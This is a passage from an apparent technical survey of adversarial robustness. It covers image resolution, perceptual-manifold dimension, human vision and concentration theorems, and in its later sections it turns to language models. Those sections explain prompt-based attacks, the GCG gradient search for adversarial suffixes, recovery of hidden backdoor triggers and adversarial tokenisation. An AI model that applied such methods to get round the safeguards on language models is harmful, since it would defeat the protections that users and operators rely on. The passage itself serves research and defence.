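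Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give another reason to let an ℓ2 budget grow as √n. The average squared pixel value of natural images is roughly the same at every resolution, so an image's ℓ2 norm also grows as √n. As resolution increased on Food-30, the norm grew 6.25-fold, while the change needed to fool the best network grew only 2.6-fold.

If the MSE needed to fool a network is proportional to n^(−k), where n is the number of pixels, then k describes how both the MSE and the total ℓ2 change vary with resolution. If k = 0, the network tolerates the same change per pixel at every resolution, as the best classifier does when resolution is raised only by copying pixels. If k = 1, it tolerates the same total ℓ2 change, so the MSE falls as 1/n. Gradient theory predicts k = 1 for networks whose scores stay the same size. If k is above 1, the network is easier to fool at higher resolution by both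 measures.

The exponents for the networks of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues in the table are least-squares fits to the logarithms of their four published values.

| Networks | How the resolution changed | k |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible classifier, any images | copied pixels | 0 |
| Adversarially trained, MNIST | copied pixels | about 0 |
| Ordinary, MNIST | copied pixels | above 1 |
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | copied pixels | about 1, judging by gradients |
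| Most robust, Food-30 | shrunken originals | 0.46 |
| Most robust, VegSeed | shrunken originals | 0.70 |
| Most robust, ResynthDB | shrunken originals | 0.90 |
| Undefended, Food-30 | shrunken originals | 0.50 to 0.90 |
| Undefended, ResynthDB | shrunken originals | 0.54 to 1.45 |

For most of the networks trained on shrunken images, k is between 0 and 1, so higher resolution made them easier to fool per pixel but harder to fool in total. In one extreme exception, the ℓ2 change needed to fool an adversarially trained MobileNet on ResynthDB fell from 0.93 to 0.32 as the resolution rose.

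The exponents for the most robust networks are rough estimates, partly because the most robust architecture changed with the resolution. On VegSeed, it was EfficientNet at 64 pixels and ResNet-50 at the other three sizes. For ResNet-50 with adversarial training at all four sizes, k is about 0.45 on both VegSeed and Food-30.

An exponent k near 1 also wouldn't be enough to identify the cause. With a fixed density bound U, the cube theorem guarantees adversarial examples within a fixed ℓ2 distance, which corresponds to k = 1. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real images or the design of neural networks.

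### The cost of choosing the label

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also ran targeted attacks towards every label, excluding images that belonged to the target class or that the network already classified as the target. They found no pair of starting class and target label for which the attack was practically impossible. For the most robust networks, the table shows the MSE that a targeted attack needed for 90% success, as a multiple of the untargeted MSE.

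| Images | Average over labels, 64 pixels | Average over labels, 400 pixels | Hardest label, 64 pixels | Hardest label, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 3.8 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| Food-30 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| ResynthDB | 3.5 | 3.9 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

In ℓ2 norm, the ratios are the square roots of these numbers, so even the hardest target label needed a change at most about 2.5 times as large as the untargeted one. The absolute MSE of targeted attacks also fell as resolution rose, by a factor of 7.5 on Food-30 and 19 on ResynthDB.

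By the theorem for targeted attacks, a fixed extra ℓ2 distance is enough to choose the label, whatever the dimension. For 30 labels of equal volume, that distance is 1.04. In the experiments, the difference in ℓ2 size between targeted and untargeted attacks rose from 1.7 to 3.2 on Food-30 and from 0.8 to 1.2 on ResynthDB, and fell from 2.7 to 2.3 on VegSeed. The extra distance was therefore modest but not constant. The untargeted attacks used a step size tuned to keep the changes small, while the targeted ones used a fixed step, which could have inflated the difference. None of the collections had more than 30 labels, so the results provide little evidence about systems with thousands of possible outputs.

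### Other things that changed with resolution

Shrinking an image reduces the size of its objects in pixels as well as n. MobileNet, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet started from weights trained on ImageNet, which suited them to objects of a certain size in pixels. The same object is more than six times as wide in a 400-pixel image as in a 64-pixel one, while a standard filter covers the same number of pixels in both. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues avoided this problem by spreading out their filters.

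The CLIP networks resize every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it, so CLIP's encoder always received 150,528 numbers. Even so, the MSE needed to fool the undefended version fell 6.5-fold on Food-30 as resolution increased. Below 224 pixels, the drop could reflect the attacker's finer control, as in Fort's experiment. Above 224 pixels, resizing merges some of the attacker's pixels, but the MSE still fell by almost half between 256 and 400 pixels. The additional detail in the pictures, the resizing method or the attack itself could explain this later drop.

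Attack settings can also produce an apparent effect of dimension. Godfrey and colleagues found that with some standard step sizes, their attack never reached the edge of its budget, so the effective budget was much smaller than the stated one. They had to choose the step size based on the budget and the number of steps, and for ℓ∞ attacks, on the dimension as well.

A similar problem may affect the adversarial training by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. Their training attack took at most 200 steps of size 0.01. If that is the ℓ2 length of each step, as is usual for this attack, the total change could not exceed 2. That is an MSE of 0.00033 for images 64 pixels wide but only 0.0000083 for images 400 pixels wide. The high-resolution networks would then have trained against attacks 39 times weaker per pixel. This can't explain the whole effect, because undefended networks also became more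 vulnerable.

Some of the changes at high resolution are also too small to store in an ordinary image file. For an undefended MobileNet on Food-30 at 400 pixels, the required MSE was 4.5 × 10⁻⁷. With 256 brightness levels, an attacker limited to that MSE can change only about 3% of the values, by one level each. An attacker who has to submit such a file may therefore need a larger change than the one measured in the experiment.

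A higher resolution can make a network more robust. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained networks adversarially at 224 by 224 pixels and tested them at widths from 192 to 384 pixels. With a fixed ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, every network was most robust at 256 or 288 pixels. One of their best networks had a robust accuracy of 56.1% at 224 pixels and 57.3% at 256. If the perturbation size it tolerated had fallen as 1/√n, its robust accuracy at 256 pixels would have been about 53%, judging by its results at 224 pixels under larger budgets.

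Singh and colleagues expected the extra pixels to strengthen the attack, but the network also classified unaltered images more accurately at the higher resolution, and this improvement outweighed the attacker's advantage. At a budget of 8/255, however, robust accuracy rose only from 30.4% at 224 pixels to 31.0% at 256, then fell to 29.8% at 288 and 27.9% at 320. For ℓ2 attacks with a constant budget per pixel, higher resolution brought only marginal gains.

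## Measurements of what networks accept, compared with human perception

Another way to study dimension is to keep the image size fixed and examine which inputs a network accepts as members of a class. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues argued that adversarial examples depend less on the dimension of the input or of the data than on the dimension of what they call the network's perceptual manifold, the set of all inputs that the network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For "cat", this set contains the cat photographs that meet this threshold, along with any patterns of static that also meet it.

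Salvatore and colleagues suggest that a set with nearly as many dimensions as the input space passes close to every point in that space, including every photograph of a dog. In that case, a network can become robust only if its perceptual manifolds, the sets of images it accepts as examples of each class, shrink towards the much smaller sets that people would accept.

### Estimating the dimension

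To sample a perceptual manifold, the researchers started from random static and repeatedly changed the image in the direction that most increased the network's confidence in the class. They kept every pixel value between 0 and 1 and stopped when the confidence passed the threshold. They collected up to a million samples per class and estimated the manifold's dimension in two ways.

The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, …, λₙ of the samples along their principal components:

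PR = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²).

For three directions with variances 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. With variances 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18 = 2, because one direction has most of the variance. In a curved set, the ratio can exceed the number of independent directions. Points spread around a circle have a ratio of 2, although each can be located by its angle alone.

The two-nearest-neighbour method (2NN) estimates the set's dimension from distances between nearby samples. For each sample, it divides the distance to the second-nearest sample by the distance to the nearest. In d dimensions this ratio exceeds m with probability m⁻ᵈ, so its median is 1.41 for d = 2, 1.035 for d = 20 and 1.0002 for d = 3,000. The formula assumes that the samples are dense, and the number needed grows exponentially with d. With too few samples, the estimate is too low. The estimates for the networks' perceptual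 manifolds were still rising at a million samples, so they are lower bounds.

| Set of images | n | PR | 2NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of cats | 3,072 | 10 | 21 |
| CLIP, "cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | at least 412 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | – |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 |
| Photographs of one ImageNet class | 150,528 | about 20 | – |
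| Standard ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 | – |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | – |

CLIP's perceptual manifold was about as large for a string of random letters as for a real description.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the estimated dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the participation ratios for horse, dog and deer were only 80 to 140, and some samples looked like those animals. Nearly all the other samples looked like noise. The relationship is loose, however, since a network with 43% robust accuracy still had ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs.

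### From dimension to distance

A simple model links dimension to distance. Salvatore and colleagues treat a perceptual manifold as a filled ellipsoid that extends in d of the n directions and is flat in the rest. In each flat direction, a random point of the cube and the ellipsoid's centre differ by two independent uniform numbers, and the mean square of that difference is 1/6. The expected squared distance from the point to the ellipsoid is therefore about

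(n − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})²,

where R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. If R is large enough, the second term vanishes. For n = 3,072, the ℓ2 distance is then 1.4 for d = 3,060 and 21.7 for d = 250.

The second term matters because a set can have many dimensions and still be small. A ball of radius 0.1 varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so its participation ratio is 3,072, but a typical random point is about 22.5 away from it. A box with sides of 0.5 also has full dimension, but it fills only about 10⁻⁹²⁵ of the cube's volume. The claim that networks accept exponentially more images than people do is about volume, which Salvatore and colleagues didn't measure.

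They measured how far each search moved from its starting point. The squared distance was near zero for the highest-dimensional perceptual manifolds and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. This matches the predicted trend, but 600 exceeds the model's maximum for any ellipsoid, which is n/6, or 512. The search doesn't minimize distance, so the measured distances are upper bounds.

These distances are also much larger than those used to measure robust accuracy. A squared distance of 600 is an ℓ2 distance of 24.5, while the standard CIFAR-10 attack moves an image by at most 1.74. The attack succeeds once any wrong label is the most likely one, whereas the search has to reach 90% confidence in a particular class.

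### What the estimates depend on

Strictly speaking, every network's perceptual manifold has full dimension, because a network's confidence varies continuously and any image above the threshold is therefore surrounded by a small ball of others above it. The estimates therefore describe how the samples spread out, which depends heavily on where the search starts.

A million images of static, generated without any network, would give a participation ratio of about 3,063 for n = 3,072 and 130,800 for n = 150,528. These are almost exactly the values for the standard CIFAR-10 network and ResNet-50. The searches apparently ended so close to their starting points that the samples kept the spread of the static. A critic who repeated the procedure starting from images of a single uniform colour reported a participation ratio of about 3 and a 2NN estimate of about 13. A uniform colour has three free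 values, so the participation ratio again matched that of the starting images.

The measurements of dimension and distance both depend on how far the search has to move from the static, so they are not independent confirmations of the theory. A search that moves only a little leaves the samples with the dimension of the static, while one that moves far can overwrite the static and lower the dimension. Both measurements do support the narrower conclusion that standard networks confidently accept images very close to random static, while robust networks generally require much larger changes.

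The comparison also depends on the fixed confidence threshold, which Salvatore and colleagues set at 80% for ImageNet. Robust networks typically have 60% to 70% confidence in photographs they classify correctly, compared with 85% or more for standard networks. A robust network's perceptual manifold can therefore exclude most of the photographs the network classifies correctly, and part of the reduction in dimension may reflect lower confidence.

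Salvatore and colleagues used photographs to represent what people accept, which is a separate problem because people also recognise a cat in a noisy photograph or in a small picture surrounded by static. The same critic made recognisable images of this kind, for which both methods gave a dimension of about 250, similar to the participation ratio of the most robust networks.

*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) used an earlier method and found a different relationship between dimension and robustness. The researchers took random flat slices through a photograph and searched each slice for an image that the network assigned to another class. Two flat sets in n dimensions generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least n, so if the search first succeeds reliably in slices of dimension d*, the class region has an effective dimension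 of about n − d*. For a CIFAR-10 network with over 90% accuracy, the effective dimension was above 3,000 for every class.

Fort and colleagues found that the dimension rose with more training data and wider networks, and that networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to noise and other image corruptions. Averaging several networks, however, improved accuracy but lowered the dimension. These results show that better or more robust networks don't always have lower-dimensional class regions. They don't directly contradict the later results, because robustness to corruption differs from robustness to an attacker, and the slices measure how wide a region looks from a given image.

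The correlation across 18 networks also can't establish what causes robustness. Adversarial training changes a network's confidence, gradients and boundaries together. Nobody had trained these networks specifically to reduce the dimension, so whether that would make a network robust is unknown.

### Comparing robust networks with people

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared networks with people directly. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust ImageNet networks labeled differently. Sixty people then chose between the same two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

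The four networks used to make the pictures agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of trials. Their average had to be 50%, because a person choosing between two networks' conflicting labels always agrees with exactly one of them. Only differences between the networks are informative, and no network agreed with people much more than the others did. In simulations, a network that shared people's categories agreed with them on about 86% of trials, the same rate at which a person's choice matched the majority choice of the other participants.

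Seventeen other robust networks, not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust networks did not agree with people significantly more often, but all 17 came from the top of a leaderboard, so the comparison covers a limited range of robustness. Adversarial training constrains a network only near its training images, and these pictures could lie far from those images.

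### Earlier studies of intrinsic dimension

Several researchers had linked vulnerability to the intrinsic dimension of the data before researchers measured the dimension of what networks accept. The number of neighbours within a distance r of a point grows as r to the power ℓ, where ℓ is the local intrinsic dimensionality. Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues studied how far an attacker must move a point to change its rank among another point's neighbours in *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (2020, first version 2017).

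Suppose a point is the 100th-nearest neighbour of a target and an attacker wants to make it the nearest. Moving it a fraction δ of the distance toward the target leaves about 100·(1 − δ)^ℓ points within its new distance from the target. Setting this to 1 gives δ = 1 − (1/100)^(1/ℓ), which is 90% for ℓ = 2, 21% for ℓ = 20 and 2.3% for ℓ = 200. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval* (2020) derives the exact distribution of the required fraction and shows that the fraction also becomes more predictable as ℓ grows.

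The result applies most directly to image search and to classifiers that copy the label of the nearest example. If photographs of a class have an intrinsic dimension of about 20, the formula implies that an attack must move an image about a fifth of the way to another image, far more than is needed to fool an ordinary network. Low-dimensional data therefore doesn't protect a network that makes errors on inputs away from the data. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) links attacks that use such inputs to the gap between input and intrinsic dimension.

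In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018), Ma, Li and colleagues used local intrinsic dimensionality, measured inside a network's layers, to distinguish adversarial examples from ordinary inputs. In a reply, *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018), Lu, Chen and Yu found that the method was ineffective when the attacker had made the examples with a different network, and of limited use when the attack's confidence varied.

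### Small changes that affect people

Several arguments that robust classifiers exist rely on human vision as evidence. But nobody can compute gradients through a brain, so researchers can test people only with image changes designed for networks.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) designed image changes to fool ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each that blurred images as the human eye does. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 or 71 milliseconds, then saw flashing patterns that interrupted further processing, and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The changes were visible, with an ℓ∞ size of 32 brightness levels. As a control, the researchers added the same change upside down, which kept its size but removed nearly all of its effect on networks.

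Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 29 were less accurate on images with the adversarial change than on images without it, and 22 were less accurate with the change than with a flipped version of it. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered so that networks would classify it as a dog. They chose the attacker's label significantly more often than chance. With unlimited time, people generally still recognised the original object.

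*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, in which the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) than with the flipped change. When 50 other people did the cat-and-dog task without a time limit, they made errors on 13.5% of altered pictures and 8.9% of controls, though the changes may simply have hidden useful details.

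Three further experiments, each with nearly 400 people, used smaller changes and unlimited viewing time. Participants saw two altered versions of the same picture, which might show an omelette, and chose which looked more like, for example, a cat. Averaged over changes of 2 to 16 brightness levels, they picked the version that networks scored higher for the named category 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. In one experiment, with changes of two levels, people picked that version on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that the attack hadn't been designed for.

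These experiments show that people are sensitive to the same patterns as networks, but they don't show that the patterns make people misclassify pictures. When participants named the object in a single picture, they made few errors even with changes of 16 levels.

Evidence from more obviously artificial pictures is mixed. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict the label a network would give to static, collages and other fooling images. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses based on features such as colour. Agreement fell to near chance when they controlled for the choice of images and labels.

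Adversarially trained networks have produced much larger effects. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered 224-by-224 colour photographs with an ℓ2 budget of 30, which is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. Spread evenly, a change of that size shifts each colour value by about 20 brightness levels. The 119 participants viewed each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal.

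After untargeted changes, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. Targeted changes made people choose the attacker's category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size designed with a standard network had almost no effect. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. Changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as those of a separately trained robust network.

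*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used images near networks' decision boundaries to steer individuals' choices. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) used models to design image changes that alter neural activity in the visual system.

Whether the people in these studies made mistakes depends on what counts as the true label. Elsayed and colleagues could use the label people choose when they have unlimited time. But if a dog photograph has been given visible features of a bird and people call it a bird, they may be right. The same problem arises when networks classify the altered CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid.

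### Do theorems about every classifier cover people?

The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues can be applied to people if a person's answer depends only on the image. The experiments don't settle whether people have the adversarial examples it predicts or whether its assumptions fail for photographs. People resist changes that fool standard networks, but those changes weren't designed to fool people. Elsayed and colleagues point out that people may be highly vulnerable to attacks that nobody knows how to construct.

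Veerabadran and colleagues cite Ford and colleagues' argument that any classifier that errs on noisy images must also have adversarial examples. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people cope well with random noise of ℓ2 size 30, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.077 per value. Suppose someone misreads 1% of the noisy copies of a photograph, and always the same ones. The limit proved by Ford and colleagues then implies that at least half of all the copies are within an ℓ2 distance of 0.18 (0.077 × 2.33) of a misread one. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, is about an eighth of one brightness level per value, which is too small for anyone to see.

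The likely explanation is that many human errors are lapses of attention, so a person who misreads an image once usually reads it correctly another time. The theorem would then apply to the answer a person gives most often, and if that answer is never wrong on the noisy copies, the theorem doesn't guarantee that any misread image lies nearby. But for at least half of the noisy copies to be more than 10 away from any misread image, the error rate would have to be below about 10⁻³⁶⁰⁰, which no experiment with random noise could confirm. Human vision is therefore good evidence that a classifier can resist the attacks that fool today's networks, but it doesn't prove that a classifier can have no adversarial examples.

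## What the theory says about discrete tokens

The best-known theorems about nearby errors assume continuous inputs, and a token can't change slightly. But concentration of measure, which the theorems rely on, also occurs in discrete spaces, with distance measured by the number of positions changed (the Hamming distance). Real text falls outside the theorems because its tokens depend on one another, not because they are discrete.

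### Random bits

Diochnos and colleagues studied inputs made of n independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The number of ones in such a string is approximately normal, with mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2. With n = 1,000, nearly every string has between 450 and 550 ones.

On the sphere, the set that expands least is a round cap. For bit strings, it is a Hamming ball, which contains all strings within a given number of bit flips of a central string. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of strings, and take the string of all zeros as the centre.

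1. The ball that holds 1% of strings contains those with at most n/2 − 2.33 · √n/2 ones.
2. An attacker who flips r bits can remove up to r ones, so expanding the ball by r raises this cutoff by r.
3. The expanded ball holds half of all strings once the cutoff reaches n/2, which takes r = 2.33 · √n/2, or about 1.16√n.
4. Any other error set of the same size expands at least as fast, so this many flips is enough against every classifier.

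For 1,000 bits, an attacker can therefore raise the error rate from 1% to 50% with about 37 flips, and to 99% with about 37 more. Flipping 37 bits at random would typically change the number of ones by only about six. These figures come from a normal approximation for large n. Diochnos and colleagues use an inequality that holds for every n and get 1.52√n flips for an error rate of 50%. They use the error-region definition, so the classifier is wrong about the altered strings.

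### Independent tokens

A token can take many values, but a similar result holds. Mahloujifar and colleagues use an inequality by the mathematician Michel Talagrand that covers every distribution with independent coordinates. If a set has probability P, the share of sequences more than ε changes away from it is at most

exp(−ε²/n) / P.

Shafahi and colleagues used the same inequality for attacks that change only a few pixels. The remaining steps are the same as in their theorem for the sphere. If a class has density bound U and its label covers at most half of the space, then with a probability of at least

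1 − 2U · exp(−ε²/n),

a random member of the class is misclassified or gets another label after at most ε changes. Shafahi and colleagues state the theorem for pixel values between 0 and 1, but the argument works equally well for tokens.

For 1,000 independent tokens, each drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, U is 1. Setting 2 · exp(−ε²/1,000) to 0.01 gives ε = √(1,000 · ln 200), so 73 token changes are enough for 99% of sequences. The size of the vocabulary doesn't matter, because the attacker can replace a token with any other.

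| Length n | Bit flips that raise the error rate from 1% to 50% | Token changes that are enough for 99% of sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 73 |
| 10,000 | 116 | 230 |
| 100,000 | 368 | 728 |

As sequences get longer, the number of changes grows, but the share of tokens changed falls from 23% to 0.7%. A sharper inequality in the appendix of Shafahi and colleagues' paper reduces the 73 changes to 67. No proof could get below about 37, because a classifier can split the vocabulary into two halves and label each sequence by which half more of its tokens come from, which works exactly like a majority vote over random bits.

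If a classifier errs on 1% of sequences of 1,000 independent tokens, Talagrand's inequality implies that 99% of sequences are within 96 token changes of an error. This holds even if some tokens are thousands of times as common as others. But the tokens do have to be independent, and words drawn independently don't form meaningful text.

### Why the guarantee disappears for real text

In real text, each token is fairly predictable from the ones before it, so only a tiny share of the possible sequences ever occur. If text carries h bits of information per token and the vocabulary has V tokens, the density bound U is at least

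2^(n · (log₂V − h)),

which grows exponentially with length.

A language model's average loss gives an upper limit on h. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 (2024) has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a token chosen uniformly at random would carry 17 bits. The model needs only about 2.6 bits per token to encode Wikipedia articles. For 1,000 tokens, U is then at least 2^14,400, and the theorem guarantees nothing unless the attacker makes about 3,150 changes, more than three times the number of tokens. The sharper inequality still requires about 2,250. A model that predicts text better would raise this lower bound on U.

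The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact loss. The simpler formula would give any guarantee with at most n changes only if the text carried at least 15.5 of the possible 17 bits per token, which would make it almost as unpredictable as random tokens.

Redundancy can make a classifier robust, so a large U does not necessarily reflect a weakness of the proof. Suppose all texts in one class use only the first half of the vocabulary, and all texts in another use only the second half. Each class then fills a share 2^(−n) of the space, so U is 2^n, even though this restriction removes only one bit per token. A classifier that checks which half supplies more of the tokens withstands any change to fewer than half of them. Real text has about 14 bits of redundancy per token, but nothing ensures that its classes differ in such a simple way.

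The theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues doesn't use U, but it requires the distribution of text to concentrate. A collection that is half English and half French doesn't concentrate, because half of the probability is on English texts, but turning a typical French text into an English one means replacing most of its tokens. These theorems don't settle whether texts in one language on one subject concentrate, which is an empirical question.

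### Small edits that change the meaning

A change of small Hamming distance can easily alter the right answer, unlike an invisible change to a photograph. Replacing "safe" with "unsafe" in a sentence about a medicine may change only one token, and a classifier that then changes its answer is correct. The new text would still count as an adversarial example under the prediction-change definition, but not under the error-region definition.

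Two texts can also be close in meaning but far apart in Hamming distance. A paraphrase can change nearly every token, and inserting one word at the start of a text moves all the later tokens by one position, which can make the Hamming distance almost as large as the text is long. The edit distance, also called the Levenshtein distance, avoids the insertion problem by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. It still compares the form of the texts, and *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a syntactic substitute for similarity of meaning.

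### What a freely written prompt can make a model do

In many attacks on language models, the attacker may write a whole message, or control a whole web page that the model reads, instead of slightly altering a harmless text. There is no original input to stay close to, so the main question is which outputs some input can make the model produce. Two theoretical papers addressed this question in 2023.

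Wolf, Wies and colleagues, in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, represent a model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved component with a small weight α and a well-behaved component with the remaining weight. They assume that the two remain distinguishable, so that each further sentence typical of the bad component adds, on average, at least β units of evidence for it. They prove that a long enough prompt then makes the bad behaviour dominate for any α greater than zero.

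The argument is essentially Bayes' rule. The initial odds of the bad component are about α to 1, and each sentence in the prompt multiplies them by about e^β. If α is one in a million and β is 1, raising the probability of the bad component to 99% takes about 19 sentences. If training makes α a million times smaller, the attacker needs only about 14 more sentences. Training that separates good and bad behaviour more sharply can help the attacker, because it increases β.

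The theorem assumes that the model has a component that behaves badly throughout. The usual summary, that a prompt can trigger any behaviour that has a non-zero probability, leaves this assumption out. Suppose a model produces a bad sentence with probability 0.001 each time, whatever came before. No prompt makes the behaviour more likely, and the theorem doesn't apply because the model has no such component. The theorem would be far stronger if a non-zero probability were enough, since nearly all language models give every token some positive probability.

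The proof also assumes that the model's output shifts with the prompt according to Bayes' rule. This assumption is natural for a model that only continues text, but less natural for one trained to answer a user's message without imitating it. The theorem covers only the model, while a deployed system may also have a filter that checks the output and blocks it. A filter can reduce the probability of some outputs to zero, although it can also make mistakes.

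In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues treat the prompt as the input to a control system. Part of the text is fixed, and the attacker adds a limited number of tokens to make a chosen output the most likely one. The researchers measure how controllable a model is by the share of pairs of fixed text and chosen output for which such tokens exist. They prove that some outputs are impossible to produce from a single self-attention layer, the component that combines information from different tokens. How far the added tokens can move the layer's output depends on their number and on the size of the layer's weights.

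They also searched for prompts of up to ten tokens for three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, using Wikipedia passages as the fixed text. The actual next token was reachable at least 97% of the time, and the model's 75 most likely next tokens were reachable at least 85% of the time. Short prompts could sometimes make even the least likely token the most likely one. These rates are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. However, they cover only a single output token, so they don't show that a prompt can control a whole paragraph.

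If a model always picks its most likely next token, each prompt leads to exactly one output, so short prompts can produce only a small fraction of possible long outputs. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^10 prompts of 10 tokens but V^100 possible outputs of 100 tokens, so nearly all of those outputs are unreachable from 10-token prompts. This does little to protect the model, because most of the unreachable outputs are gibberish and an attacker would usually accept any of many texts with a certain meaning.

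Getting a model to produce a particular output isn't always harmful. A model that repeats passages on request can output almost any text, but an attacker who has to supply the passage learns nothing new from the output.

Neither paper's argument relies on high dimension. In the first, the required prompt length depends on the weight of the bad component and the evidence per sentence. In the second, the limit depends on the layer's weights and the number of added tokens. Neither argument includes the claim that most inputs lie close to an error.

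### Searching without small steps

Even if a suitable prompt exists, the attacker still has to find it. With a vocabulary of 128,000, there are about 10^102 sequences of 20 tokens, far too many to try. An image attack can follow the gradient in many small steps, but replacing a token changes the embedding at that position in a single step.

The difficulty of the search depends on how the tokens' effects combine, as well as on the number of sequences. If each token adds a separate amount to the attacker's score, the attacker can find the best token for each position independently, so 20 × 128,000, or about 2.6 million, trials are enough. If the 20 tokens instead work like a password, and a partly correct guess doesn't improve the score, the attacker may have to try a large share of all 10^102 sequences. Language models fall somewhere between these extremes, because replacing one token often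 improves the score a little, but the effect depends on the other tokens.

An attacker with white-box access can use gradients to choose which token replacements to try. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's embedding, then multiplies it by the difference between the new and old embeddings to estimate how much the replacement would change the loss. This estimate would be exact if the model were linear, but over a jump from one token to another it can be badly wrong, even in sign.

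GCG, a search method that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses gradients only to shortlist replacement tokens for each position, then runs the model on a sample of them. With 256 candidates for each of 20 positions, the shortlists contain 5,120 replacements in total instead of 2.6 million.

A huge search space can also contain many strings that work, even when a particular one is hard to find. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, analysed data from a 2023 competition in which researchers looked for hidden triggers, strings that training had linked to particular unwanted outputs. With full access to the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they found strings that produced these outputs about 99% of the time, but their recall of the true triggers was only about 0.17, against a baseline of 0.14. Maloyan attributes the gap to the rapid growth in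 the number of possible triggers.

### Different tokens for the same text

Splitting the same text into different tokens can't alter its meaning, because every character stays in place. A vocabulary usually contains both whole words and fragments, so a model could receive "revolution" as a single token or as "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". A tokeniser, the program that converts text into tokens, always produces the same standard sequence for a given text, and ordinary training uses only that sequence. The number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text. A ten-letter word can be cut in nine places, so it would have 2⁹, or 512, versions if every fragment were in the vocabulary.

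In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on questions about the letters in words. The model answered 94.0% correctly with standard tokens and 64.2% with random alternatives. Its accuracy fell to 6.1% when the researchers searched for the most damaging alternatives.

At each step, the search moved to the best tokenisation within a few token edits, so it didn't need to examine every alternative. The number of such neighbours grows only with the square of the sequence length. Fine-tuning the model on randomly chosen tokenisations raised accuracy under the same attack to 69.6%, without reducing accuracy on standard tokens or adding computation when the model runs. A stronger search might lower the 69.6%.

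Spelling questions are probably an unusually hard test, because splitting a word differently changes how directly the model can read its letters. On other multiple-choice tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that hadn't been fine-tuned for the task lost less accuracy under random tokenisation. Its score fell from 81.4% to 79.5% on physical common sense and from 54.8% to 50.2% on completing descriptions of events. These tests didn't search for the worst tokenisation.

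This attack also requires the ability to submit tokens directly. Someone who can only type text into a chatbot can't choose among the alternative token sequences, because the tokeniser produces the standard one. For anyone who can submit tokens, the result is a clear adversarial example, because the right answer has certainly stayed the same.

### Certificates for edited text

For text, it is sometimes possible to certify a classifier's answer by checking every possible change. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, checked every single-character edit to news articles and found up to 85,686 texts within one edit of an original. The number of texts grows exponentially with the number of edits, so they couldn't check every text within two edits.

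Their faster method limits how much each edit can change the classifier's scores. If the top label leads by 2.7 points and one edit can change the lead by at most 1 point, no two edits can change the predicted label. To prove such a limit, they extended edit distance from characters to the sequences of vectors inside the network, found a Lipschitz constant for each layer, and multiplied the constants. They also rescaled the layers during training to keep the overall constant at 1.

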